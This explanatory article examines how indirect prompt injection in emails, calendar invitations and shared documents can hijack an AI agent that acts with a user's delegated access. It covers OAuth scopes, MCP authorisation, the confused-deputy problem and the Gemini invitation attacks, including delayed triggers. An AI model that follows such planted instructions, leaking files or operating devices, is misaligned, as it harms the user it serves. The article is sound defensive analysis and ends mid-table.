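# How a hijacked AI agent can move across a user's email, calendar and cloud storage, and what limits it

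## What does it mean for an agent to be hijacked while acting as its user?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as those for searching a mailbox, creating a calendar event or opening a file. Many agents work inside a person's own accounts through delegated access, which is permission for software to act in that person's name and do only what that person is allowed to do. Anyone who takes control of the agent can therefore use that access, and a piece of text can be enough to take control.

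In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in content that the agent reads, such as an email, an invitation or a shared file, and the agent may follow them as if they came from the user. An agent is hijacked when it follows an outsider's instructions while it still has the user's access. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Letting an agent work in a manager's mailbox fits poorly with this advice because the mailbox is likely to contain sensitive information.

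### The agent loop

Take an invented case. Maya, a purchasing manager, asks her agent to arrange a meeting with a supplier by email. The agent has a connector for her mail, another for her calendar and another for her files; a connector is a set of tools for one outside service, together with the permission to use them. The work then runs in a loop, which Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe in general terms:

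1. The program that runs the agent passes Maya's request to the model, along with a description of each tool.
2. The model outputs a structured call, for instance a search of the mailbox for the supplier's name.
3. The program executes the call and adds the result to the model's context, the body of text from which the model produces its next output. Here the result is the email thread.
4. The model outputs the next call, perhaps a search for free slots on Thursday, and the cycle repeats until the meeting is in the calendar.

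Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one turn of this loop as a formula:

*aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ )*

The action *aₜ* at step *t* is a tool call or a message to the user. The model *f* samples it from a probability distribution, so the same situation can produce different actions on different runs. That distribution depends on the user's prompt *p*, the trajectory *Tr* (every earlier call and its result) and the memory *M*, which persists between sessions. Maya's request is *p*. The supplier's emails enter through *Tr* when the agent opens the thread, and they help determine every later action.

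An outsider wrote one of the messages in Maya's thread, perhaps from a mailbox he had broken into at the supplier. In it, he instructs the agent to find the competing bids in Maya's files and include the figures in its reply.

### Why an email can steer the agent

The problem looks much like SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the commands in advance so that the database never executes the typed text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no place to put such a barrier. A model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from all the text so far. Maya's request and the supplier's email go through the same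 computation, and nothing in it ensures that the model follows only Maya's instructions.

Developers can partly defend against this by marking the email as outside content, training the model to prioritize the user's instructions, or scanning incoming text for attacks. David C grants that these techniques make an attack harder, but objects that they impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. He thinks prompt injection will probably never be completely fixed the way SQL injection was. The security technologist Schneier (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, goes further and sees no way to block these attacks as a class without new fundamental science. Both are expert judgements about how current models work, and only testing can show how often a particular model follows planted text.

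Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, trace the term "prompt injection" to September 2022, when the attacker was usually the person typing at the chatbot. In indirect prompt injection, which followed in 2023, the user is the victim. The attacker plants instructions in a web page or document and waits for someone's application to retrieve it. The paper also points out that planted instructions need not overcome a model's safety training if they ask for something the model would do anyway. For an office agent, that includes opening files and answering emails.

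Maya's task doesn't allow the agent to ignore every instruction in an email. If the supplier writes that Thursday would suit him better than Wednesday and asks her to move the meeting, a useful agent moves it. Siu and colleagues therefore reject definitions that count any prompt in outside content as an attack. They define an indirect prompt injection as a case where the agent follows instructions from a source without the authority to give them and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. Moving the meeting to Thursday is harmless because it serves Maya's task, while opening the folder of competing bids meets both conditions. A request to add a third person to the invitation is a borderline case, and Maya's one-line instruction is not detailed enough to resolve it.

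The definition is hard to apply because enforcing it would require knowing which piece of text caused a given action, where that text came from and what the user wanted. Siu and colleagues call the functions that would provide this information "oracles" and concede that perfect versions may not exist, since the information lies inside the workings of a neural network.

### What the outsider has gained, and what he lacks

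The outsider in Maya's thread can now influence her agent, but he does not have her password or her access tokens, the credentials that software uses to prove to a service what it is allowed to do there. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists agent manipulation and token theft as separate threats. In the first, injected content turns an agent with genuine authority to the attacker's goal, while in the second, the attacker copies a credential and replays it from somewhere else.

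With a stolen token, the outsider could query Maya's mailbox from his own computer, look at the results and try again. If he can only influence the agent, he depends on it to read his message, follow it and have a tool that can do what he wants. He also can't see what the agent finds unless some action sends it to him. But several familiar remedies don't work against him. Changing Maya's password leaves his message in the thread, and an alarm for sign-ins from unknown devices won't go off because he never signs in.

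An attacker who influences the agent can sometimes obtain credentials too, because mailboxes hold sign-in codes and reset links. Brodt and colleagues list an August 2024 demonstration against Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, in which a malicious email led to the leak of multi-factor authentication codes. The attacker's influence can also outlast the task. A planted message can stay in the mailbox until a later search brings it back into context, and if the agent copies the instructions into its long-term memory, they return in every session.

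David C's upper bound on the possible damage is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The actual damage can be much smaller. In its account of agent testing, *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) says that an attack's success depends on both how the agent interprets the planted content and which controls its environment enforces.

### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of failure, the confused deputy, long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare wanted its compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, to collect statistics on how people used the programming language. The staff therefore gave the compiler permission to write to the protected directory that held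 the statistics file. The company's billing file was in the same directory.

Users of the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the right to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing information. The code that produced the debugging output was correct when it was written but, as Hardy explains, became wrong when the staff added the licence. From then on, the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and whoever was running it, and could not specify which applied to a particular write.

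*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the pattern to four conditions: a user lacks some privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. If the outsider counts as the user, Maya's case fits well. He cannot open her files, but her agent can, and it opens them because of what he wrote. The only loose fit is the request, because he wrote to Maya and the agent came across his message while doing her work. If Maya counts as the user, the first condition fails, since she is allowed to open all of those files.

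Much therefore depends on who lacks the rights. The Australian Signals Directorate describes the confused deputy as a highly privileged agent that a user with few privileges manipulates into doing what the user could not do directly. That fits a shared company agent better than Maya's, which has no rights beyond her own. Surapani and colleagues cover her case when they say that untrusted content from a tool borrows the authority of the human at the top of the chain. An inbox lends itself to this because the agent is allowed to read it and instructions can arrive through it.

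The agent also differs from Hardy's compiler in that it has only Maya's authority but takes direction from the text of two people, whereas the compiler had two authorities and obeyed one person. This difference affects the remedy. Hardy proposed the capability, a single reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for his own debugging file, but he could not give it one for the billing file because he held none. The same idea would help Maya if her agent received capabilities for only the thread and the calendar, because it could not then reach the bids.

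It would help less if the task needed the bids, for example if Maya wanted the agent to prepare her for the negotiation as well as arrange the meeting. Her legitimate use of the folder and the outsider's use of it would then require the same capability. *DelegateGuard* (2026), which proposes tying capabilities to the purpose of a task, proves that a monitor that checks permissions but ignores the content and quantity of what passes cannot prevent leaks through a channel that is both permitted and visible to outsiders. An email reply to the supplier is such a channel.

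David C considers a language model "inherently confusable", unlike a classical confused deputy, which programmers can repair. He advises designers to limit what a confused model can do, and thinks the useful safeguards are ordinary program code that constrains the agent's actions whatever the model outputs.

### Does "lateral movement" fit?

In ordinary network security, lateral movement is how an intruder spreads to other systems after breaking in. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, defines it as the techniques adversaries use "to enter and control remote systems on a network", often by passing through several machines and accounts to reach a target. An intruder might take over one laptop, find an administrator's credentials on it and use them to enter a file server. The catalogue's examples include using stolen access tokens, sending phishing mail from a colleague's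 genuine account and putting malicious content in shared folders.

Maya's agent could reach her mail, calendar and files before the planted message arrived, so one can reasonably doubt that anything moves when the agent goes from one to another. Reco, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, argued this forcefully in an article it contributed to The Hacker News (2026). Defenders usually picture an intrusion as a series of stages, including lateral movement, and hope to catch the intruder at one of them. According to Reco, whoever compromises an agent inherits its combined access at once and skips every stage. Reco has a commercial interest in this claim, which overstates what an email can do. The outsider in Maya's thread doesn't know what files she has and has to get her agent to search them.

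*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues the same side more carefully. It defines "semantic privilege escalation" as a sequence of tool calls whose combined effect exceeds what anyone meant to authorise, although the agent has permission for each call. Maya's agent is allowed to read the bids and to write to the supplier. Nobody meant it to write to the supplier about the bids, but a check that examines each call separately finds nothing wrong.

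Other writers count this as movement. Brodt and colleagues apply the term lateral movement to any spread from the first point of compromise to other agents, users, applications or systems. They say it travels through shared data, messaging channels and the broad permissions that people give to agents. Schneider, in *AI agents as attack pivots*, proposes "agent-mediated lateral movement" as a third kind, alongside movement through networks and movement through stolen identities, because the attacker never touches the credentials. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) makes a more cautious claim, that influence passing from a weak agent to a more capable one "resembles lateral movement", carried by natural language instead of program code.

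Brodt and colleagues apply their broad definition of lateral movement inconsistently. They mark it in 11 of the 36 incidents and studies they tabulate. These include an attack that began with a post on the code-hosting site GitHub and ended in a victim's Gmail, but not GeminiJack, an attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise in which a shared document or calendar invitation triggered a leak of corporate data.

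The disagreement is about whose reach to measure. The agent's reach stays the same throughout, while the outsider's grows. At the start he could put text into one email thread, and a few tool calls later he is influencing what happens in Maya's calendar and file storage, where he could previously neither read nor write. A designer could put barriers at those crossings between applications, but would tend to overlook them if the attack were described without any notion of movement.

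From here on, lateral movement means going from the first place an attacker gains influence to other applications, data or people, whether or not the attacker gains new permissions. An attacker moving within Maya's account uses permissions her agent already holds. To move to a colleague, the attacker must hijack the colleague's agent too, for instance through an invitation that it reads. If this succeeds, the attacker can use the colleague's access as well.

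## What access does an agent hold once email, calendar and storage are connected?

Maya gave her agent access when she connected her mail, calendar and files, before the supplier's message arrived. Most connectors get access through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets an application use someone's account without receiving the password. Many agents reach their connectors through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI agents to outside tools. MCP bases its authorisation rules on OAuth 2.1, a draft successor to OAuth 2.0.

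### From the consent screen to the tool call

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the version published on 28 July, sets out the exchange. Without its finer technical checks, it runs like this for Maya's file connector:

1. The agent's program contacts the connector without a token. The connector refuses the request, points the program to the authorisation server (the sign-in service that issues tokens) and may list the scopes it requires.
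2. The program generates a secret and opens Maya's browser at the authorisation server. The address includes the scopes it wants, the connector it wants them for and a scrambled version of the secret.
3. Maya signs in and sees the consent screen, which names the application and lists the scopes. If she approves, the authorisation server sends an authorisation code, a short-lived string, back to the program through her browser.
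4. The program exchanges the code and the original secret for an access token. A thief who intercepted the code would lack the secret and could not use it. The authorisation server may also issue a refresh token, which the program can later exchange for new access tokens without involving Maya.
5. The program attaches the access token to every request it sends to the connector, including every tool call.

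The model outputs a call to search the files, and the program adds the token, so the model never needs to receive it. The outsider in Maya's thread can therefore use her access without holding any credential himself.

A connector made by another company usually needs a second grant of access. MCP forbids connectors from accepting or passing on tokens meant for other services, so the connector can't forward the agent's token to Gmail or Outlook. It needs its own token from Google or Microsoft, with scopes those companies define. Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP*, the documentation for one such connector, mentions storing a token for each user.

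Refresh tokens let an agent keep working when its user is away. An application requests them through the `offline_access` scope, which Microsoft describes as letting the application see and update data even when the user is not using the application. The scope adds no other permission, and Microsoft's standard sign-in library requests it by default. With this scope, Maya's agent can sort her mail at three in the morning, and a planted message can hijack the agent then.

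Some connectors skip these steps. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and a connector that runs on Maya's computer should instead take its credentials from its local environment, for example a saved key.

### What the service can check

Suppose the hijacked agent searches Maya's files for the name of a rival supplier. The call passes every check. The connector confirms that the token is valid, has not expired and was issued for this connector by the authorisation server. The connector or the storage service behind it confirms that the scopes cover the search, and the storage service returns only files that Maya may open.

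The request contains the name of the tool, the search terms and the token. It would be identical if Maya had asked for the same search, so the service cannot detect that a supplier's email prompted it. The agent's program could in principle attach a note about whose words led to each call, but it would first need a way to determine that, and Siu and colleagues assign this task to oracles that may not exist.

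The July 2026 revision of MCP left this gap as it was. The announcement listed six changes to authorisation (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The main one defends against mix-up attacks, in which an attacker misleads a program about which authorisation server issued a code, so that the program sends the code to the wrong server. Agents are more exposed to this than most software because one program deals with many servers. When a reply names the server that issued it, the program must now check that name against the server it asked. The protection is partial because servers "should" include their name but are not required to. If the name is missing, the program may proceed unless the server has advertised that it always includes one.

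Two other changes also concern the program's identity. It must tie its registration details to the authorisation server that issued them, and it must declare its application type when it registers automatically. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also deprecates that form of automatic registration in favour of having the program publish a description of itself at a fixed address. Model Context Protocol (2025) already required a token request to name its intended connector in June of that year, although this rule is sometimes mistaken for part of the 2026 revision.

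Tabata (2026) reviews all six changes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Agentic AI Foundation) and concludes that they add no fundamentally new authorisation concepts. The changes clarify which server, program and credential belong together. That protects against stolen or misdirected credentials, but not against a hijacked agent, which presents the right token to the right connector.

When a call needs a scope that the token lacks, the connector refuses it and names the missing scope, and the program can then ask Maya for more access. The revision clarifies that the new request should include every scope the program requested before as well as the missing one, so that other operations don't lose permissions they need. Scopes therefore accumulate, which can increase how much a hijacked agent can reach. If Maya let the agent edit files for a report in August, the token it uses to arrange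 a meeting in October can probably still edit files.

The connector's developer also strongly influences which scopes the program requests first. If the connector's refusal in step 1 lists scopes, the program should request those. Otherwise, it should request every scope the connector publishes as supported. The Model Context Protocol specification intends that published list to be the minimum for basic functions, but if a developer publishes a longer list, the program will request more scopes.

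### The effective-permission rule

A scope sets an upper limit on what the application may do, and the user's own rights set another. Microsoft explains the rule for Graph, the interface through which applications reach Microsoft 365 data. Under delegated access, an application can do only what both limits allow:

*effective permission = scopes granted to the application ∩ the user's own rights*

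The symbol ∩ means the overlap between two sets, here two sets of permitted actions. In Microsoft's example, an application receives the scope `Files.Read.All` on behalf of a user named Tom. Despite the word "All", the application can read only the files Tom can already open, whether he owns them, a colleague shared them with him, or he has access through a team or an assigned role.

With application permissions, the application signs in as itself with no user present, so its access is not limited to what a particular user can reach. An application that holds `Files.Read.All` as an application permission can read any file in the organisation. Microsoft allows only two kinds of senior administrator to approve such permissions. For mail and calendars, administrators can also restrict the application to particular mailboxes.

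Three files at Maya's company show the difference. The last three columns give the agent's access under each permission.

| File | Maya's own rights | `Files.Read`, delegated | `Files.Read.All`, delegated | `Files.Read.All`, application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing bids, in her own storage | Read and edit | Can read | Can read | Can read |
| Supplier contracts, shared with her team | Read only | No access | Can read | Can read |
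| Salary list, in the personnel department's storage | None | No access | No access | Can read |

Under delegated access, Maya's agent can't exceed Maya's own rights. Even with `Files.ReadWrite.All`, it can't edit the supplier contracts or open the salary list, because Maya can't, and hijacking the agent doesn't change that. But every column lists the bids as open to the agent, so the supplier's attack needs no rights beyond Maya's.

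Users can also have access to more than they realise. If someone in finance shared a folder with the whole company by mistake, Maya has access to it even if she has never come across it, and an agent with `Files.Read.All` can find it by searching for the right words.

### Scopes for mail, calendar and files

The table lists access from narrow to broad within each service. It shows only the last part of each Google scope name, with a dash where Google has no close match. The right-hand column assumes the agent has tools for everything the scope permits.

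| Access | Google | Microsoft Graph, delegated | What a hijacked agent could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mail:** headers only | `gmail.metadata` | `Mail.ReadBasic` | See who writes to Maya and the subject lines, without the text |
| **Mail:** send without reading | `gmail.send` | `Mail.Send` | Write to anyone in Maya's name, without searching her mailbox |
| **Mail:** read | `gmail.readonly` | `Mail.Read` | Search all her messages, including sign-in codes and reset links |
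| **Mail:** read, draft and delete, without sending | – | `Mail.ReadWrite` | Also change or delete messages and leave drafts for her to send |
| **Mail:** read, send and delete | Full Gmail scope | `Mail.ReadWrite` with `Mail.Send` | Find information, email it out and delete the traces |
| **Calendar:** free and busy times only | `calendar.events.freebusy` | – | Learn when she is busy, without learning why |
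| **Calendar:** events without descriptions or attachments | – | `Calendars.ReadBasic` | See the titles and times of her meetings |
| **Calendar:** read events in full | `calendar.readonly` | `Calendars.Read` | Read agendas, notes and meeting links |
| **Calendar:** read and change | `calendar` | `Calendars.ReadWrite` | Also create, alter and delete events |
| **Files:** those the user selects | `drive.file` | `Files.Read.Selected` | Reach the files she picked; with Google's scope, also files the application created |
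| **Files:** read all that she can open | `drive.readonly` | `Files.Read.All` | Search everything, including what colleagues shared with her |
| **Files:** read and change all that she can open | `drive` | `Files.ReadWrite.All` | Also overwrite and delete |

Free/busy access would be enough for the agent to find Maya a free slot. Cronofy, a scheduling company, offers a connection that requests only free/busy access, the list of the user's calendars and the user's basic profile from Google. Microsoft's narrowest calendar scope still shows event titles, and for a purchasing manager even a title such as "Final round with supplier B" may be confidential.

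File selection works well on Google's side. The application opens a file picker, Maya chooses a document, and `drive.file` gives access to that document. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* recommends that developers use the picker with this scope. Microsoft's nearest counterpart lasts only a few hours after each selection and is limited to a particular kind of Office add-on. Microsoft tells developers not to use it for direct calls to Graph. Those calls can use `Files.SelectedOperations.Selected`, which covers individually approved files, but it requires an administrator's consent, and by default `Files.Read.All` does not. Unless her company has tightened its policy, Maya can therefore let an agent read every file she can open more easily than she can limit it to a few.

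Google's safeguards follow a similar pattern. The company classes its most sensitive scopes as "restricted", and public applications that request them may need to pass its verification. Its list of restricted Gmail scopes includes `gmail.metadata`, which exposes only headers, but not `gmail.send`. This makes sense as a ranking of privacy risks, because the sending scope reveals nothing in the mailbox. Chilkat's *About GMail SMTP OAuth2 Scopes*, a note for programmers, confirms that it gives no access to read or modify mail. But sending is one of the most useful powers for a hijacked agent, particularly when a different connector supplies the files.

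Each of these scopes specifies a kind of data and a kind of operation. No mail scope is limited to Maya's thread with one supplier, so she can't use the consent screen to grant only the access her task needs.

### Four ways to connect an agent

The rule and the table apply most directly to a third-party connector, whose scopes Maya can read before she approves them. A single approval can let a Microsoft 365 connector from Airia, a software company, read and send mail, manage inbox rules, create events, edit contacts, and upload and share files. Unique's Outlook connector requests `Mail.ReadWrite` but not `Mail.Send`, so its tools can prepare drafts but not send them. The user sends them from Outlook.

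In this arrangement, the connector's set of tools is a third limit. The agent can't delete a file through a connector that has no delete tool, even if the token allows deletion. But the connector's operator can change the tools without asking Maya. An attacker who breaks into the operator's systems can bypass the tools and use the stored tokens for anything their scopes permit.

When an assistant is built into an office suite, the same company runs the assistant, the mailbox and the storage. No access has to be granted to a second company, so the user usually sees no consent screen listing scopes. The provider decides which applications the assistant can reach, and administrators decide which features to switch on, but the main limit is the user's own permissions. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, works with the mail and documents that its user already has permission to view.

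A browser agent, which clicks and types on web pages, has even more access if it uses a browser in which Maya is already logged in. Websites identify her by a session cookie, a credential that the browser sends with every request. Scopes don't apply, so the agent can do whatever the pages allow Maya to do, including changing settings and sharing folders, on every site where she is logged in. For example, no scope can limit it to free/busy times, so a browser agent that opens Maya's calendar sees the whole calendar. The only remaining limits are the restrictions that the agent's maker builds in and any page that requires her password again.

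In the fourth arrangement, an administrator sets up the access, to a degree that varies between organisations. UT Austin's guide for staff and students, *Apps and Connectors* (2026), lists ten applications that administrators had enabled in ChatGPT as of 15 June. Users still had to connect and authorise each application themselves. The guide lists Outlook email, Outlook calendar and SharePoint file storage separately, so users can connect the calendar without the mail. For Anthropic's assistant Claude, the university instead enabled a single Microsoft 365 connector. According to the guide, Claude's connectors should not reach anything that the user cannot open directly, while a ChatGPT application's access depends on the application, the connected account and the workspace settings.

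Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes an option called "zero-touch setup", which removes the need for each user to authorise a connector. An administrator authorises it once through the organisation's sign-in system, and users inherit the access through their groups. The connector is already in place when they first log in.

Under this option, Maya never sees the consent screen, so she cannot review the connector's name and scopes or refuse them before it goes live. She may not know that the agent she asks to arrange a meeting can also search her files. However, central approval allows a security team to examine a connector more carefully than a busy manager would, choose narrower scopes for everyone and prevent staff from approving a malicious application by mistake. But the team approves the connector with an average group member in mind, while the harm from a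 hijacked agent depends on what each member can open.

Administrators can also change which actions agents can take after the accounts are connected. During one fault, OpenAI reported that write actions for some ChatGPT workspace connectors had switched off automatically, and told administrators they could turn them back on from a settings page. According to UT Austin's guide, which cites OpenAI's documentation, changing an application's permissions in ChatGPT affects only when ChatGPT asks before acting and gives it no new access.

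Administrators may instead give an agent application permissions so that it can run in the background for a whole department. This is the riskiest form of the fourth arrangement, because a hijacked agent can then reach data that the person it is helping is not allowed to see. It is also a classic confused deputy problem.

### Whose name appears in the logs

With delegated access, the service acts in the user's name. Microsoft says of one delegated permission, which covers business scenario data, that access "will be attributed to the signed-in user". If Maya's agent sends the bids to the supplier, the message comes from her address and the mailbox records the action under her account. The log may also identify the application that presented the token. An investigator could then see that Maya's account acted through a particular connector, but not whether she or the supplier's email prompted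 the action.

A browser agent leaves investigators even less evidence. The website receives Maya's session cookie from her browser and may record nothing that distinguishes the agent's clicks from hers. When an agent uses application permissions, the log identifies the application, but investigators need other records to find out whom the agent was working for.

Under the July revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), programs should identify themselves in every request, instead of only at the start of a connection. Programs supply this information themselves, so it helps with record-keeping but doesn't prove which program sent the request. The revision also standardizes the names of the fields that carry trace identifiers. If every company involved supports these fields, an investigator can follow a tool call from the agent's program through the connector to the service behind it. To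 find the planted message, the investigator would still need a record of what the agent read before making the call.

Some companies now give agents their own accounts. Microsoft does so through Entra Agent ID, part of its system for managing sign-ins and permissions. An agent with its own identity can appear in logs under its own name, and an administrator can suspend it without locking Maya out of her account. Microsoft also blocks certain high-risk Graph permissions, both delegated and application, for all agent identities. If a developer lists one as required for an agent, the system rejects the request.

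The block limits an agent's permissions, and neither a consent screen nor a careless administrator can override it. It gives less protection against the attack on Maya, which needs only ordinary permissions to read files and send mail. Giving the agent a separate identity doesn't determine how much it can reach either. That identity can hold delegated permissions, which are limited by the user's own rights, or application permissions, which don't depend on those rights.

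### Connectors that change after approval

A connector can change after someone approves it. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked changes to the tools, instructions and permissions of connectors available in Claude and ChatGPT from mid-May to the end of June 2026. It found at least one change in 931 of 2,517 connectors, or 37%. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors connectors for such changes, so it has a commercial interest in making them look frequent and dangerous.

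The 37% combines changes of very different weight:

| Change | Number |
|---|---|
| New tools in existing connectors | 1,686 |
| Rewritten tool descriptions, which affect when the model calls a tool | 1,127 |
| Tools that accept different inputs | 664 |
| Connectors that began adding their own instructions to the model's context | 283 |
| New OAuth scopes requested | 86 |
| Connectors that changed the network address they communicate through | 50 |
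| Read-only connectors that gained tools for creating, editing or deleting | 21 |
| Individual tools reclassified from read-only to able to write | 12 |
| Connectors that gained a new place to display output, such as a desktop application | 8 |

A rewritten description may only correct a typo. The clearest increase in risk was in the 21 connectors, fewer than 1% of the total, that went from read-only to being able to write. New instructions appeared in 283 connectors, partly because ChatGPT had just introduced a field for them. The model reads these instructions along with everything else in its context, so whoever writes them can also steer the agent.

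The two directories together held 1,442 connectors when PromptArmor's charts begin and 2,468 when they end. The figure of 2,517 is higher than both, so it presumably includes connectors that were added or removed during that period, and PromptArmor would have observed many of them for less than six weeks. The headline rate of one change every nine minutes would make about 6,700 changes over six weeks, but the published categories add up to about 3,900, and PromptArmor doesn't explain the difference. It also claims that changes rarely come with a notice or a new request for consent, but gives no figures for this.

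Even so, its individual examples show how much an approved connector can change. Slack's connector grew from 14 tools to 32, and its scopes from 1 to 34. Dropbox's went from 3 to 10 tools that could write. The Google Drive connector gained tools for deleting, sharing, uploading and overwriting files, and the number marked as destructive rose from 9 to 16.

Whether such a change takes effect without the user's approval depends on the original grant. If Maya had given a Drive connector the full `drive` scope in early May, its token would already have allowed deletion, so a new file-deletion tool would have needed no further approval. If she had granted only `drive.readonly`, Google would have refused the tool's first call, and the connector would have had to ask her for a broader scope.

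## How does an instruction in one application reach the others?

Maya's agent is one model that uses the email, calendar and cloud storage connectors from a single context. Text from one application can therefore influence what the agent does in another, so the supplier's email can affect a file search as easily as a reply. Permissions determine which applications a hijacked agent can use.

Other assistants divide the work among several agents, which could in principle keep text from one application away from the tools of another. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested such a design by attacking Google's Gemini web and mobile applications and a version of Google Assistant that runs on Gemini. They used only their own accounts, reported the results to Google on 22 February 2025 and published them that August. The assistants ran on models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash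 and 1.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced, so the study is better evidence about the architecture than about how today's Gemini would respond.

### How Gemini divided the work

In these assistants, the user talked to an orchestrator, a model that plans a task and hands parts of it to specialised agents. If the user wanted a meeting with a colleague, the orchestrator could start the Calendar agent, whose tools found a free time and sent the invitation. Other agents covered Gmail, Drive and Google Home (which controls lights, heating and other household devices), and the Utilities agent covered functions of the phone. The available agents and tools varied between devices.

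Google had separated the agents in two ways. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, so the Calendar agent could not call the Home agent on its own. Each agent also worked in a private context and returned only its output to the orchestrator. A Calendar agent hijacked by a planted instruction should therefore have been able to use only calendar tools.

### How the planted text got through

In one demonstration, a meeting invitation opened the windows of an apartment:

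1. The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title.
2. The victim asked Gemini about his upcoming events. The orchestrator started the Calendar agent, which retrieved them.
3. The Calendar agent returned the list to the orchestrator, including the attacker's title. The title was now part of the context from which the orchestrator produced its next outputs.
4. The orchestrator answered the question. It did nothing else yet, because the planted instruction applied only once the user had written something ordinary, such as a word of thanks.
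5. The victim thanked Gemini. The orchestrator started the Home agent, which opened the windows.

Both restrictions held throughout the attack. The Calendar agent never started another agent, and its context stayed private. The attack was another case of the confused deputy problem, this time within a single product. It succeeded because the restriction on starting agents covered only which component gave the order, and that component was always the orchestrator. Nothing checked whose words had led the orchestrator to give it.

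Private contexts didn't help because the attacker's text travelled in the agent's legitimate output. The victim asked what was in his calendar, and the invitation's title was part of the correct answer. A Calendar agent that withheld titles would have blocked the attack, but it would have been little use for finding out what a meeting was about.

The delay in steps 4 and 5 was meant to get around a restriction. According to Brodt and colleagues, developers had begun to limit how many agents an assistant could start in a single inference (one run of the model) when its context contained untrusted data. Delaying the instruction moves the action to a later inference, which begins with a message the user really wrote. The delay also makes the cause harder to see, because someone whose boiler comes on just after he thanks his assistant has little reason to suspect an invitation.

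Nassi and colleagues call this a "1/2-click" attack. It works only after the victim asks about his meetings or email, but the researchers expect an average user to do this several times a day. They also anticipate versions that need no question, because some software already runs a model on incoming messages to summarise notifications.

### Fourteen scenarios in five classes

The study sorts its scenarios into five classes according to what the planted text reaches:

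| Class | What the planted text reaches | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | The current conversation | Abusive replies, spam, phishing |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Later conversations, through Gemini's "Saved Info" | Disinformation |
| Tool misuse | Other tools of the agent that read the text | Deleting or adding calendar events |
| Automatic agent invocation | The tools of a different agent | Opening windows, turning on a boiler, switching lights |
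| Automatic app invocation | Other applications on the phone | Downloading a file, locating the user, streaming video of the user, leaking meeting titles, leaking email, spreading a worm |

In the tool misuse scenario, the victim asked Gemini to read out the week's events, and the Calendar agent deleted one at random. The attacker needed no second application because the Calendar agent had tools for both reading and deleting events. Splitting an assistant into one agent per application does not protect against this attack, but a read-only calendar permission would.

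In automatic agent invocation, text that one agent reads can trigger another agent. For example, the Calendar agent read an invitation that led to a command for the Home agent. The attacker can then cause actions that the first agent could not perform itself.

Automatic app invocation reaches applications outside the assistant. The orchestrator started the Utilities agent, which opened a web address on the victim's phone. In one demonstration, the address opened Zoom, and the phone joined the attacker's meeting and streamed video of the victim. In others, it opened the browser, which sent the attacker's server a request that revealed the phone's IP address and approximate location. These attacks worked only on Android, because they relied on its permissions for launching applications. Zoom's access to the camera did not depend on the permissions the victim had given the calendar, so a list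 of the agent's scopes would have understated what a hijacked agent could do on that phone.

The researchers describe carrying out 11 of the 14 scenarios themselves. For disinformation, they cite an earlier demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. They infer phishing from their spam demonstration, in which Gemini recommended a crowdfunding project and supplied a link, because an attacker could replace that link with one to a fraudulent site. They extrapolate the worm from the email leak.

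The researchers describe three entry points for planted text: the title of an invitation, the subject line of an email and the title of a shared document. The evidence is strongest for invitations. The researchers also used emails to stream video and to leak a subject line. The evidence is weakest for documents. The paper's summary table names Google Docs as the entry point for the scenarios that poison the conversation or memory, but its text says that invitations triggered the conversation attacks. On their project page, Nassi, Cohen and Yair say that they demonstrated every attack in the paper with a calendar invitation, which doesn't match the paper's account of the email attacks.

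An invitation also has to get into the calendar. Users can set Google Calendar to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they have responded by email. The stricter settings would stop many strangers, but they would do little for Maya, whose supplier is a known sender. According to the paper, Google warns users that the known-senders setting may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts, which could discourage people from choosing it.

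In the paper's detailed demonstrations, no instruction moved from the calendar into the mailbox or from an email into stored files. Instructions in calendar invitations reached household devices, Zoom and the browser, and the attack that leaked email started in an email. The same route probably existed between the Gmail and Drive agents, a fairly safe inference because they worked under the same orchestrator as the Home agent.

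### How the study scored the danger

Nassi and colleagues rated the scenarios with a risk assessment method adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They scored six factors from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks, and averaged them to get a likelihood. The last column below gives their estimate for an assistant with five defences they propose.

| Factor | Typical scenario | Phishing | With the proposed defences |
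|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop) | 3 | 1 |
| Expertise | 2 (a computing graduate) | 2 | 1 |
| Window of opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 2 (the victim's email address) | 2 | 0 |
| Preparation time | 3 (less than a day) | 3 | 0 |
| User interaction | 2 (a frequent request) | 0 | 2 |
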